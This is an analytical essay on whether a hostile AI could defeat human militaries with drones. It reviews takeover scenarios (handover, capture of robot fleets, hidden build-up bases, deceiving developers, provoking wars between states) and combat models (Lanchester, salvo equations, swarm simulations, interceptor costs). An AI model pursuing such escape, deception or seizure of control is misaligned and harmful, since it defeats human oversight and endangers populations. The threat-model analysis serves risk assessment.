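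An army with depth, meaning reserves and supplies spread over a large territory, can lose its forward units and keep fighting. Biddle's evidence for this is strong, but it comes from ground war, where an attacker has to fight through one position to reach the next. A one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 km can fly over those positions. Against drones, depth mostly means having too many targets in too many places for one attack to destroy, and a country with a dozen irreplaceable electrical transformers has little depth in this sense. Depth would help more in the traditional way if the AI had to occupy ground, which would require ground robots or human allies.

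The world's roughly eight billion people can repair power lines, report drones by telephone and replace soldiers who die. An attacker that destroyed every existing army would still face populations able to raise new ones. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would partly offset the human advantage in planning and engineering, but not in physical labour. People are also targets, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned that small armed drones could hunt down all the men of fighting age in a city. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, recounts his warning sceptically and notes that military revolutions have often been less radical than their advocates presumed. Still, cost alone would be weak protection. At the $1,000 per soldier that Founders Pledge estimates, killing a billion people would cost $1 trillion. The $1,000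 estimate comes from a front where the soldiers were already within range, and reaching people scattered across continents would cost much more.

*Deterrence by partial failure.* A defence might prevent an attack that it couldn't fully stop. If the AI attacked and only half succeeded, people would know it was hostile, and the surviving governments would try to shut it down. Let V be what victory is worth to the AI and W what it expects from continuing to wait, and suppose that failure is worth nothing. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success p satisfies

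p × V > W, or p > W ÷ V.

If an AI expected to gain 80% of the value of victory by waiting, attacking would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 80%. Defences that cut its chance from 95% to 70% would deter it, even though it would probably win if it attacked.

Frelinger and Mueller, who both helped write the RAND report on AI and warfare, propose something similar for states in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), they also reject the idea that the first country to build very advanced AI would inevitably dominate the rest.

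It is less clear that this would deter an AI acting for itself. If it expected its developers to retrain or replace it next month, it would gain little by waiting and might accept a 30% chance of success. It might also keep copies of itself hidden where no government could find them, so that failure would harm it much less than losing a war harms a state. And it could misjudge its chances, as many governments have before starting wars they lost.

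## The case that the outcome depends on how the AI gets its drones

An AI that could choose when to attack would try to improve its position first. On the acquisition view, the position it reaches largely decides the outcome before any drone takes off, because the AI might start the war with a country's whole arsenal or with only rented computers.

Most published scenarios start from one of three positions or a mix of them. In a *handover*, people give the AI command of their weapons and industry. In a *capture*, it takes control of drones and robots that people built for themselves. In a *build-up*, it starts with no force and builds one at a hidden or protected base. The table roughly shows what humans would still have when the fighting began.

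| | Handover | Capture | Build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | Few that work without the AI | Crewed forces and any drones the AI failed to take | Nearly all |
| Factories | Older plants; the AI runs the new ones | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Communications | Networks that the AI runs or watches | Suspect until somebody checks them | Mostly working, perhaps infiltrated |
| Warning time | Probably none | Little or none | Possibly months or years |

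Warning time is the hardest entry to judge, because people can watch a factory go up and still not know whom it will serve.

### Handover

The "race" ending of AI 2027, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a handover in detail. A fictional American company finds signs that its best model is working against it. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to the old model rather than to the company. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead.

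In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both governments create special economic zones where AI does the planning and human workers build factories to its instructions. By 2029 the two countries have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. The two AIs then arrange a peace deal and design a joint successor, which has no rival.

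In this scenario, the AI uses biological weapons in mid-2030 that kill most people within hours. Drones only hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, so even a perfect defence against drones would save hardly anyone. The drone armies matter more before the killing starts, because by then everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humans.

The long wait also weakens deterrence by partial failure, which depends on the AI judging its chance of success too low to attack. If people trust the AI more each month, it can wait while that chance rises. Good defences might postpone the attack, but they wouldn't prevent it if their owners later gave the AI control of them.

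Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a hostile AI would want factories because it would need electricity and spare parts after the people who supply them are gone. He expects the AI to get its factories by asking. Investors would want to put money into a superintelligence, governments would fear falling behind China, and AI companies are already rich enough to buy carmakers. He admits he finds the scenario's speed hard to believe. American industry took about three years to convert to war production in the 1940s, and the scenario has superintelligences doing something similar in one.

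### Capture

In a capture, people lose control of their machines without meaning to. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots in the service of an enemy, either a hostile state or an AI acting for itself. The paper counts self-driving vehicles and other mobile robots along with drones, and the total is far larger than the US government's civilian and military workforce. If many models shared a flaw, one break-in could give an attacker control of them all.

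A captured drone counts twice, because the AI gains it and its owner loses it. If the AI takes a share s of a fleet and humans keep the rest, then

AI's drones ÷ humans' drones = s ÷ (1 − s).

If the AI took control of 10% of a military's drones, it would be outnumbered nine to one, but with 90% it would have the nine-to-one advantage. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the drones all run the same software. An army whose fleet was split equally among five unrelated systems could lose one system completely and still have 80% of its drones.

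The ratio probably overstates the AI's advantage. Most civilian robots carry no weapons, and somebody normally has to fit an FPV drone with its battery and warhead, so captured drones in a warehouse are useless until the AI finds someone or something to prepare them. Owners who noticed the attack could also cut the power. But an army that grounded its whole fleet as a precaution would have no drones to use when the fighting started.

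Much of the harm might fall on civilians. For example, Vermeer and colleagues consider a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach that could disrupt a third of American container shipping. Repairs would be slow if robots had already taken over the work and few trained people remained. The RAND team thinks that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk of a successful capture in most settings.

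*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, mixes capture with handover. A rogue AI called Agent-4 escapes by spreading copies of itself over the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it. Many nations put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it secretly gains access to military software elsewhere. Yet Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate their chance of taking over at 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight one another. The United States still has more computing power and a loyal AI that is improving quickly, and the rogue AIs have not captured any country's nuclear command. They settle for a secret deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space.

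The 10% is a judgement inside a story, so it is poor evidence about how such a war would go. The second story also assumes a more competent American government and slightly easier progress in making AI loyal than the first. But forecasters with much the same view of what AI can do gave the rogue AI an easy victory in one story and a small chance of winning in the other, and much of the difference came from what humans still held.

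Captured drones would also leave the AI dependent on human industry. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective, control of key physical systems, people who would help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. A captured fleet might give it some control over physical systems, but drones can't run a power station. Causing extinction is harder than defeating militaries, though, and an AI that had beaten the armies could try to force people to keep the power stations running.

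### Build-up

In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky discusses how AIs could build up their forces. People who realised what was happening could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers, so the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories, make plans and build military equipment. A human ally could acquire the site and be its official owner, so the authorities might struggle to spot the danger. The AIs could also turn a company's own server farm into their headquarters while its managers saw only convincing signs of ordinary work.

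The AIs at the headquarters would then buy more land and computers and build more factories. Karnofsky thinks the headquarters could become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People might know that the AIs were breaking rules without realizing how large the threat was. If they did realize, the AIs could move underground or split up among several sites. He thinks strict limits on the use of AI wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could multiply in a world with plenty of spare computing power.

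Humans would start this war with nearly all the resources, so the AI would depend heavily on secrecy. A drone force is harder to hide than computers, since buying thousands of tonnes of explosives tends to attract more official attention than renting servers. Karnofsky doesn't say how many drones an AI headquarters could make before anyone noticed. He also allows for AIs that already operate military drones, and for robots that people build with hidden back doors. In those cases the AI would be given its forces or capture them, rather than build them itself.

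In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, the AI safety researcher Clymer imagines the war that might follow. He calls the story his worst nightmare and says it isn't a prediction. The AI in the story hides bases under large canopies on every major continent. When human militaries strike back, many of their targets turn out to be decoys. The AI disables satellites, keeps its real bases moving, and eventually makes missiles and drones faster than its enemies can replace their losses.

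But by that point, the AI has tricked the United States and China into a war that used up most of their conventional long-range missiles. Pathogens have killed a large part of humanity, and the armies can't find the experts they need to repair their equipment. The militaries are already crippled when Clymer's hidden bases defeat them, so his story offers little support for the idea that such bases could defeat intact ones.

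Real geopolitics would also be messier than Karnofsky's account assumes. If human-level AI arrived around 2036, rival states would probably have spent the preceding years competing over chips, raw materials and stolen software. A state that expected to lose the race might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The first developer's lead might last only six months to two years, a short time to find useful work for hundreds of millions of AI workers. Their inventions would still have to be designed, tested and manufactured. A worried government might also assign them to weapons, mines and drones that guard territory before general research.

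This makes a quiet build-up less likely, but it doesn't clearly help the defenders. A government that feared missile strikes would want its AI laboratory to have thick walls, its own power supply and a small, isolated staff. Such a laboratory would closely resemble Karnofsky's headquarters, and the AI would not have had to trick anyone into building it. Governments in a crisis would also find it harder to cooperate against an AI.

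### Disagreements that aren't really about drones

People can agree about every battle and still reach opposite conclusions about the war. The AI's overall chance of winning is

P(win) = Σ P(starting case) × P(win from that case).

Suppose, for illustration, that two analysts agree the AI would win 95% of the time after a handover, 40% after a capture and 10% after a build-up. The first analyst gives the three cases probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and gets an overall chance of 81%. The second gives them 10%, 30% and 60%, and gets about 28%. More evidence about interceptors or jamming might move both estimates a little, but it wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about how the AI would get its drones.

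Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether people would start the war with powerful AIs on their side. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the race ending gives AI superpowers to only one side, and he wants people to have their own loyal AIs. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make such AIs.

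Amodei and Biddle also consider different starting conditions. Amodei's "unbeatable army" belongs to a state that already has an arms industry, while both sides in Biddle's wars began with armies. Biddle's evidence applies most directly to a build-up, where humans still have their reserves, and is of little use for judging a handover, where the AI may command those reserves.

### Whether this avoids the military question

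A military analyst could fairly object that the acquisition view doesn't address whether air defences could stop a mass drone attack. Its only conclusion is that the defences would fail if the enemy already controlled them, which nobody disputed.

In a reply in the comments on *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano says he expects people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail "than to win a clean war". For example, a general might give an order and find that the machines ignore it. He concedes that stressing these easier routes could make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thinks they would only buy time. But he sees a similar problem with stressing the robot army, since people would be in trouble with or without one.

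Christiano was answering Carl Shulman, a researcher who also discussed these questions with Karnofsky. Shulman had complained that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking his scenarios had no robot armies. He agreed that AIs could win by other means or act earlier, but said they would end up controlling armed force either way. Christiano accepted that there had been a misunderstanding about how his scenarios end. Shulman also suggested a mixed outcome in which AIs take over the United States and China, along with their robot armies, while Japan's robot army stays under human control. Japan's generals would then need to know whether their defences worked.

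Christiano's reply is convincing for a handover, where the decisions that matter come years before any attack. It is much weaker for a capture or a build-up, because humans would begin those wars with most of the factories and many of the weapons. The result would then depend on ordinary military factors such as numbers, production and how fast each side adapts.

If people kept strong defences that didn't rely on the AI, it would have to gain control of more before an attack made sense, which would give people longer to catch it. The AI might not be able to wait that long. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the rogue AIs force a crisis while their chance of winning is still only 10%, because the loyal American AI will soon be far ahead of them.

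## What numbers and coordination are worth: Lanchester and salvo equations

If an AI has to win its war by fighting, the outcome depends heavily on how much a side gains from having more drones and coordinating them. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester, an English car engineer, worked out equations for the value of numbers in combat, and RAND has recently applied them to autonomous aircraft. A naval officer later devised equations for warships with missiles, and these fit one-way attack drones better.

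### The square law

Suppose two forces, A and B, shoot at each other. Every unit can reach every enemy, and a unit that has destroyed its target switches to another at once. If one unit of A destroys α units of B per minute, and one unit of B destroys β units of A, then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides gives

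αA² − βB² = constant.

In Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant until one side has nothing left, so its sign shows in advance who will win. According to Davis, doubling a force used to double its power, but machine guns and modern artillery made a force twice as large four times as deadly.

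In RAND's example, which ScienceBlog reports, 300 advanced autonomous jets meet 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The two strengths are

jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
drones: 950² = 902,500.

The drones win, and √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 of them survive. ScienceBlog describes the jets as killing nine aircraft for every one they lose, but that ratio would hold only if the two sides were equal in number. Here the drones lose 646 to destroy 300 jets, or just over two for each jet.

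The 950 drones win by a thin margin. With 890 drones, the jets would win and about 45 of them would survive. ScienceBlog also writes that the drones win every time, which is true of the equations because they always give the same answer for the same starting numbers. If chance decided each kill, at the same average rates, the 950 drones would win about nine times in ten by a rough calculation.

RAND took the factor of nine from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Since √9 = 3, three times as many Mustangs would have matched the jets. The RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about as much as any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses another RAND analysis, of an air war in which American fighters had an advantage of 27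 to 1 and being outnumbered still hurt them. At 27 to 1, the break-even point is a little over five enemies for each fighter.

A superhuman designer might do better than any of these ratios. But under the square law, a force outnumbered ten to one needs weapons 100 times as lethal to break even. The law therefore favors an AI with a great many ordinary weapons over one with a few brilliant ones.

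It also affects what each side can afford. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. If the same ratio applied in the example, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 jets, roughly a third less than the force they defeated.

### When numbers count for less

The square law assumes aimed fire. If gunners can't see individual targets and simply fire into an area, they hit more often when more enemies are in it. Each side's losses then depend on both sides' numbers:

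dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB.

Here α and β measure kills per shooter for each target in the area. Dividing and integrating as before gives

αA − βB = constant.

This is Lanchester's linear law, under which strength is lethality multiplied by the number of units. It also describes a series of duels, in which extra units have to wait their turn. In RAND's example, the jets would have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and about 194 of them would survive.

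So the 950 drones win under the square law but lose to the same force under the linear law. If strength grows with numbers to the power n, the drones win only if n is above about 1.9, very close to the square law's 2.

Air combat may not come so close to a square law. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined data from several air campaigns and found that they did not follow a square law within battles. Air combat was instead asymmetric between attack and defence, which they argue air power theory has obscured by stressing the offensive and the concentration of force. The campaigns involved crewed aircraft, which break off and go home, whereas expendable drones never have to. Still, RAND's example is also a battle between aircraft that shoot at each other, so the evidence bears on it directly.

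Most cheap drones don't fight like that. A Shahed destroys at most one target, and an interceptor drone that rams it is destroyed too. Three hundred interceptors, each with a 90% chance of a kill, will stop about 270 attackers whether 300 or 3,000 arrive. Outnumbering the attackers helps the defender only by giving it a second try at those it missed.

The choice of law also decides what coordination is worth. Lanchester used the square law to explain why admirals such as Nelson tried to fight an enemy fleet one part at a time. For example, suppose ten countries have 100 fighters each, all of the same quality, and an AI can attack the countries one after another. Their combined strength is

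10 × 100² = 100,000,

which a single force of about 316 fighters would equal. Joining up would more than triple their effective numbers. Under the linear law it would add nothing, because 10 × 100 is 1,000 either way. An AI commanding one worldwide force might have this advantage over a human alliance, though it would lose some of it if jamming cut its drones off from one another.

### Salvos

Lanchester's battles proceed as a steady exchange of fire. Missiles arrive in bursts, and Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, published equations for that kind of fighting in 1995. If A warships fire one salvo at B warships, then

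ΔB = (sA − dB) ÷ h.

Here ΔB is the number of B's ships that the salvo puts out of action. The symbol s is the number of missiles from each attacking ship that would hit if nobody stopped them, d is the number that each defending ship can stop, and h is the number of hits that put one ship out of action. The same equation with the sides exchanged gives A's losses:

ΔA = (s′B − d′A) ÷ h′,

where s′, d′ and h′ are the values for B's missiles, A's defences and A's ships. A negative answer counts as zero, and neither side can lose more ships than it has.

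The subtraction makes losses very sensitive to small changes near the limit of the defence. Suppose ten ships each fire four good missiles at ten others, each of which can stop three missiles and is lost after two hits. The defenders lose (40 − 30) ÷ 2 = 5 ships. If each attacker fires five missiles instead of four, a 25% increase, the defenders lose all ten.

Hughes treats hits and interceptions as exact quantities. In 2005 Michael Armstrong published a stochastic version, which treats them as random and gives a range of possible losses. The difference matters most when attack and defence are evenly matched. Suppose 20 drones each have a 50% chance of being on course to hit, and the defence can reliably stop ten. On average ten are on course, so Hughes's equation gives no hits. But more than ten will be on course in about 41% of raids, and the average over all raids is nearly one hit, because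 interceptions left unused in one raid can't stop drones in another.

### Waves and layers

A raid's timing can matter as much as its size. Suppose a defence can engage 40 drones per wave, kills 90% of those it engages, and reloads fully between waves. An attacker that sends 120 drones in three equal waves would get 12 through on average, but 84 if it sent them all at once.

| How 120 drones arrive | Engaged | Destroyed | Leakers |
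|---|---|---|---|
| Three waves of 40 | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Two waves of 60 | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| All at once | 40 | 36 | 84 |

Arriving together gets seven times as many drones through. To get 84 through in waves of 40, the attacker would need 840 drones.

However, human staffs already know how to overwhelm a defence by concentrating arrivals in time. In 1942, British Bomber Command began using timetables and navigators to send its aircraft through the German night-fighter zones in one dense stream, because each zone could direct only a few interceptions an hour. A superhuman AI's extra gain is therefore only its improvement on a good staff's timing. If the staff's drones arrived in two groups, perfect timing would raise the number getting through by 75%, from 48 to 84.

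An attacker can gain far more from finding a weakness that several layers of defence share. Three independent layers that each stop 70% let through

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

If a shared weakness, such as a corrupted radar picture, cuts each layer to 30%, they let through

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

Out of 1,000 drones, 343 get through instead of 27. An attacker that hadn't found the weakness would need to send about 12,700 drones to do as much damage.

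If the layers worked normally on nine nights out of ten but failed together on the tenth, average leakage would rise from 2.7% to about 5.9%, and most of the leakers would arrive on that tenth night. A defence with an excellent record against ordinary raids could therefore still be vulnerable to an enemy that could time its attack for such a night.

### What simulated swarms show

Simulations can include movement, which these equations leave out. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 armed attackers flying at one valuable target while armed defenders tried to stop them. The attackers followed fixed rules that kept them together, headed them toward the target and steered them away from nearby defenders. A computer searched for the defenders' best flight paths separately for each force size from one defender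 to 70.

The number of defenders needed depended on how the model treated those that had probably already died.

| Effect of a probably dead defender on attackers | Defenders needed if attackers' weapons reach 10% further | Defenders needed if defenders' weapons reach 10% further |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving them away at full strength | 21 | 21 |
| Fades as its chance of survival falls | 52 | 37 |
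| Stops once its chance of survival falls to 50% | 65 | 30 |

The figure of 21 comes from an error that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". The computer's solution protected the target with defenders that were almost certainly dead, because the attackers kept avoiding them. The solution was the same whichever side had the longer-range weapons, which strongly suggests that the shooting hardly mattered. The other two models closely matched what happened to the target in 200 simulations in which individual drones were lost by chance, while the model with the ghost herding error always predicted that the target would survive.

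Walton and colleagues warn that none of these counts is a calibrated estimate of what a real battle would require. The attackers avoided defenders, but a one-way attack drone has no need to, so herding may not work on it at all. The defenders also had optimised paths while the attackers followed simple rules, which is the reverse of what people fear from a superhuman AI.

Planning helped in a separate run, where 25 defenders with longer-range, faster-firing weapons faced 100 attackers. When the defenders stayed in place, some attackers got past them and destroyed the target. The same defenders protected the target much better when the computer chose their paths. That run used the ghost model, but the other models gave similar results.

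Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, instead had their defenders fly straight at the middle of the attacking swarm. They varied the numbers and weapons on both sides and looked for a formula that fitted all the results. For N attackers, they found an effective number of

N_eff ≈ 5e^(−1.8r) × N × f^0.6,

where r is the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers', and f is the attackers' rate of fire divided by the defenders'. The defenders need to number about twice N_eff to succeed. With equal weapons, that means about 83 defenders against 50 attackers. Defenders with two-thirds of the attackers' range and twice their rate of fire would need about 99, so a planner could pay up to 20% more for each of the longer-range drones.

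Under Lanchester's square law, the number of defenders needed would rise with the attackers' rate of fire to the power 0.5, and under the linear law to the power 1. The power of 0.6 in the simulated battles is much closer to the square law, but RAND's 950 drones would still be too few. At that power, they would need to outnumber jets nine times as lethal by 9^0.6 ≈ 3.7 to one, which would take about 1,120 drones. Clark and colleagues give 0.6 only as an approximate figure for one scenario, so it is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the campaign data.

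The formula fails when the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value. Below that range, the attackers' effective number rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Clark and colleagues think this probably happened because the attackers swerved around defenders at a certain distance, though they didn't vary that distance to check. If they are right, defenders whose weapons couldn't reach that far rarely got a good shot. An AI that knew the range of every interceptor could try to keep its drones just outside it. That would work less well against guns placed beside the target, since a one-way attack drone eventually has to come within their range.

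*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, most clearly shows how much cleverer tactics add once a side has competent ones. It pits 10 to 16 defending drones against 8 to 12 intruders that make random evasive turns. The defence succeeds only if it intercepts every intruder before any reaches a protected site.

When each defender chased the nearest intruder, the defence intercepted about 80% of intruders but succeeded in only 14.6% of trials, because several defenders would chase the same intruder while another flew past. Assigning targets so that a defender covered each intruder raised success to 94.6%. Allen then used game theory to plan against intruders that respond as well as possible to the defenders' moves. This raised success to 96.8%, removing about 41% of the remaining failures, and the statistical analysis gives a 99.9% probability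 that the improvement is real.

Most of the improvement came from sensible assignment, which needs only an ordinary algorithm. The game-theoretic gain might be larger against an enemy that reacts, since the simulated intruders couldn't see the defenders and made scripted turns. But the defenders were faster than the intruders, knew where every drone was and could always communicate, which a real force couldn't count on. Allen left out faster intruders because the simulation couldn't represent high-speed interceptions realistically.

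### How much perfect coordination would add

An attacker also has to assign drones to targets. If 40 leakers each pick one of 40 equally valuable targets at random, they will hit about 25 of them, because some will pick the same target. Perfect assignment hits all 40, or 57% more. The gain is smaller if there are many more drones than targets, or many more targets than drones.

Combining this with the 75% gain from better timing would make an attack a little under three times as effective. That probably overstates the AI's advantage, since a competent human staff wouldn't choose targets at random. A threefold gain would be a serious military advantage, but having more drones can easily outweigh it. If 1,200 drones instead of 120 arrived at once in the earlier example, 1,164 would get through instead of 84, nearly 14 times as many. Finding the shared weakness multiplied the number that got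 through by almost 13. On this arithmetic, an AI would gain more from intelligence about the defences, or from making more drones, than from coordinating them perfectly.

The value of coordination can't always be stated as a number of extra drones, though. In another of Clark and colleagues' simulations, underwater robots divide up a search area and some are lost on the way. If the robots share data, the survivors can take over a lost robot's part of the search. The results with and without communication followed differently shaped curves, so no fixed multiple of the number of robots working without communication would reproduce the benefit. Similarly, in a long drone campaign, a force that constantly reassigned its survivors might keep going after losses that would leave gaps throughout an uncoordinated one.

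The equations also assume that the two sides can find each other, although much of the case for containment depends on hiding. They assume that neither side retreats and that lethality stays fixed throughout a battle, when both sides would be changing their tactics and weapons. They give equal weight to every drone that gets through, whether it hits an empty hangar or a city's only transformer.

Lanchester's equations also leave out reinforcements. In RAND's example, the drones destroy all 300 jets and have 304 of their own left, with a strength of about 92,500. Just 102 new jets would have a strength of 9 × 102² ≈ 93,600. If they arrived before any new drones did, they would narrowly win a second battle.

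## Cost and production: who can replace losses faster

A side can send reinforcements like those only if it can afford them and its factories can make them in time. Comparisons of cost usually start with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to destroy one drone, divided by what that drone cost the attacker. If an interceptor costs c and hits with probability p, the defender needs 1 ÷ p of them on average for each kill. Against a drone that costs C,

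cost-exchange ratio = c ÷ (p × C).

If a $4 million missile always hits, shooting down a $50,000 drone costs the defender 80 times the drone's price. If the defender instead uses $3,000 interceptor drones and half of them hit, each kill costs $6,000, or 12% of the attacking drone's price.

### What drones and interceptors cost

Estimates of the Shahed's price differ by a factor of about five. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that Russia can build one for as little as $35,000. The news site Dagens, citing Iranian manufacturers, puts the Geran-2, Russia's own version, at about $165,000 and the price Russia pays for a Shahed at $193,000. A purchase price includes the seller's profit, which may explain part of the gap.

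Interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky says over 60% of them succeed. The table uses his figure for interceptor drones and an assumed 100% hit rate for every other weapon. APKWS is a small guided rocket that Ukraine's F-16 fighters can fire, and NASAMS and Patriot are ground-based missile systems. The Patriot price comes from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

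| Interceptor | Price each | Ratio against a $35,000 drone | Ratio against a $165,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | 0.14–0.24 | 0.03–0.05 |
| APKWS rocket | about $30,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| NASAMS missile | just over $1 million | 29 | 6 |
| Patriot missile | $3–4 million | 86–114 | 18–24 |

The disagreement over the Shahed's price therefore matters little for the Patriot, which costs far more than any estimate of the drone's price, or for the interceptor drone, which costs far less. It could matter for the rocket, because two rockets per kill would cost more than the lower estimate for a Shahed but much less than the higher one. The rocket's price also leaves out the cost of flying the F-16.

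Zelensky's 60% figure may be too high. According to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Ukrainian interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed a little over 1,500 drones, or one for every 4.2 sorties. If the interceptors that failed to destroy a drone were never reused, each kill cost $12,600 to $21,000. Zelensky's own estimate, in UNN's *Russia is reducing missile production and directing finances towards mass drone production*, is about $10,000. By any of these figures, the defender still spends less than $35,000 per kill.

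Decoys raise the defender's costs further. Foam-and-plywood decoys make up about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks, so a defender who couldn't distinguish them from real drones would need 50% more interceptors for each real drone.

Speed is a bigger problem for the defender. Russia's new jet-powered drones reach 650 km/h, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), while the cheap interceptors described by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 fly at about 300 km/h. Ukrainian firms can design faster interceptors, but making them cheaply in bulk is much harder. As of September, nobody had paid for production on the scale needed, according to Zoria's *Money, not engineering, is what stands between Ukraine and Russia's fastest drones* (2026). An AI could try to repeat this by redesigning its drones, making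 each version just good enough to escape the cheapest interceptor.

### What the ratio leaves out

A bad ratio doesn't make an interception a mistake. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of destroying a $20 million transformer, and a $4 million missile has a 90% chance of stopping it. The missile saves an average of

0.9 × 0.5 × $20 million = $9 million,

so firing it is worthwhile even though it costs 80 times as much as the drone.

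The ratio also doesn't account for how much money each side has. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's. At a ratio of 0.12, a defender could keep pace by spending about an eighth of what the attacker spends, which Ukraine might barely manage, but at a ratio of 80 even the United States would struggle against a serious industrial rival.

A defender also has to pay for interceptors it doesn't use, because each interceptor drone protects an area a few tens of kilometres across and the attacker chooses where to strike. A country that stocked each of 20 regions for a full raid would have to buy 20 times as many interceptors as it used in one night. That would raise the ratio from 0.12 to 2.4 for the first raid, though the unused interceptors would still be available for the next.

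Even a rich defender can run out of missiles before it runs out of money. Iran launched roughly 4,400 drones in the 2026 war. Firing one $4 million Patriot missile at each would have cost about $17.6 billion, a little over 1% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that President Trump proposed that year. It would also have taken about twice as many modern Patriots as CSIS thinks the United States had.

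### Stocks running down

From late 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down drones and missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement fired at ships. A destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, some of which it needs for other weapons, and it normally has to return to port to reload them. American industry makes about 125 SM-6 interceptors a year, according to Gulf News, so filling one destroyer's cells with them would take about nine months of output.

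The fighting with Iran used missiles much faster. In the 12-day war of June 2025, US forces fired over 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, and about 80 naval SM-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. CSIS estimated that the US had about 2,200 modern Patriots and 452 THAADs before the 2026 war began on 28 February, and fewer than 827 Patriots and 278 THAADs by late July. *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026) reports that people who had seen the Pentagon's data called these estimates close to the internal figures. In December, the Egyptian news site El Balad relayed a New York Times count of more than 1,500 Patriots gone and just under 1,700 left. CSIS counts only the two newest versions, which may explain some of the difference.

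Replacing the missiles will take years. Before the war, manufacturers made about 620 Patriots and 96 THAADs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). But the United States received only 172 Patriots in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), probably because allies buy much of the output. CSIS estimates imply that about 1,370 Patriots were gone by July. Replacing them would take about eight years at 172 a year, or just over two if the United States kept all 620. The Pentagon plans to raise capacity to 2,000 a year by 2030, and the main obstacle is the supply of solid rocket motors. A missile normally arrives three to five years after Congress funds it, according to Mark Cancian of CSIS in Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness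 challenges, experts say* (2026).

Drones account for only part of these losses. Patriot and THAAD exist mainly to stop ballistic missiles, for which CSIS sees "no good alternatives", although Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD* notes Ukraine's complaint that the Americans also used Patriots against Shaheds. The defence did not collapse, and CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* concludes that Iran's attacks did not diminish American operations. But commanders started letting some projectiles land on empty parts of their bases to save interceptors.

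CSIS thinks enough missiles remain for any plausible war with Iran, but it worries more about a second war, for example with China. A hostile AI could wait for such a war or help cause one, as the AI does in Clymer's story.

### Who makes the drones

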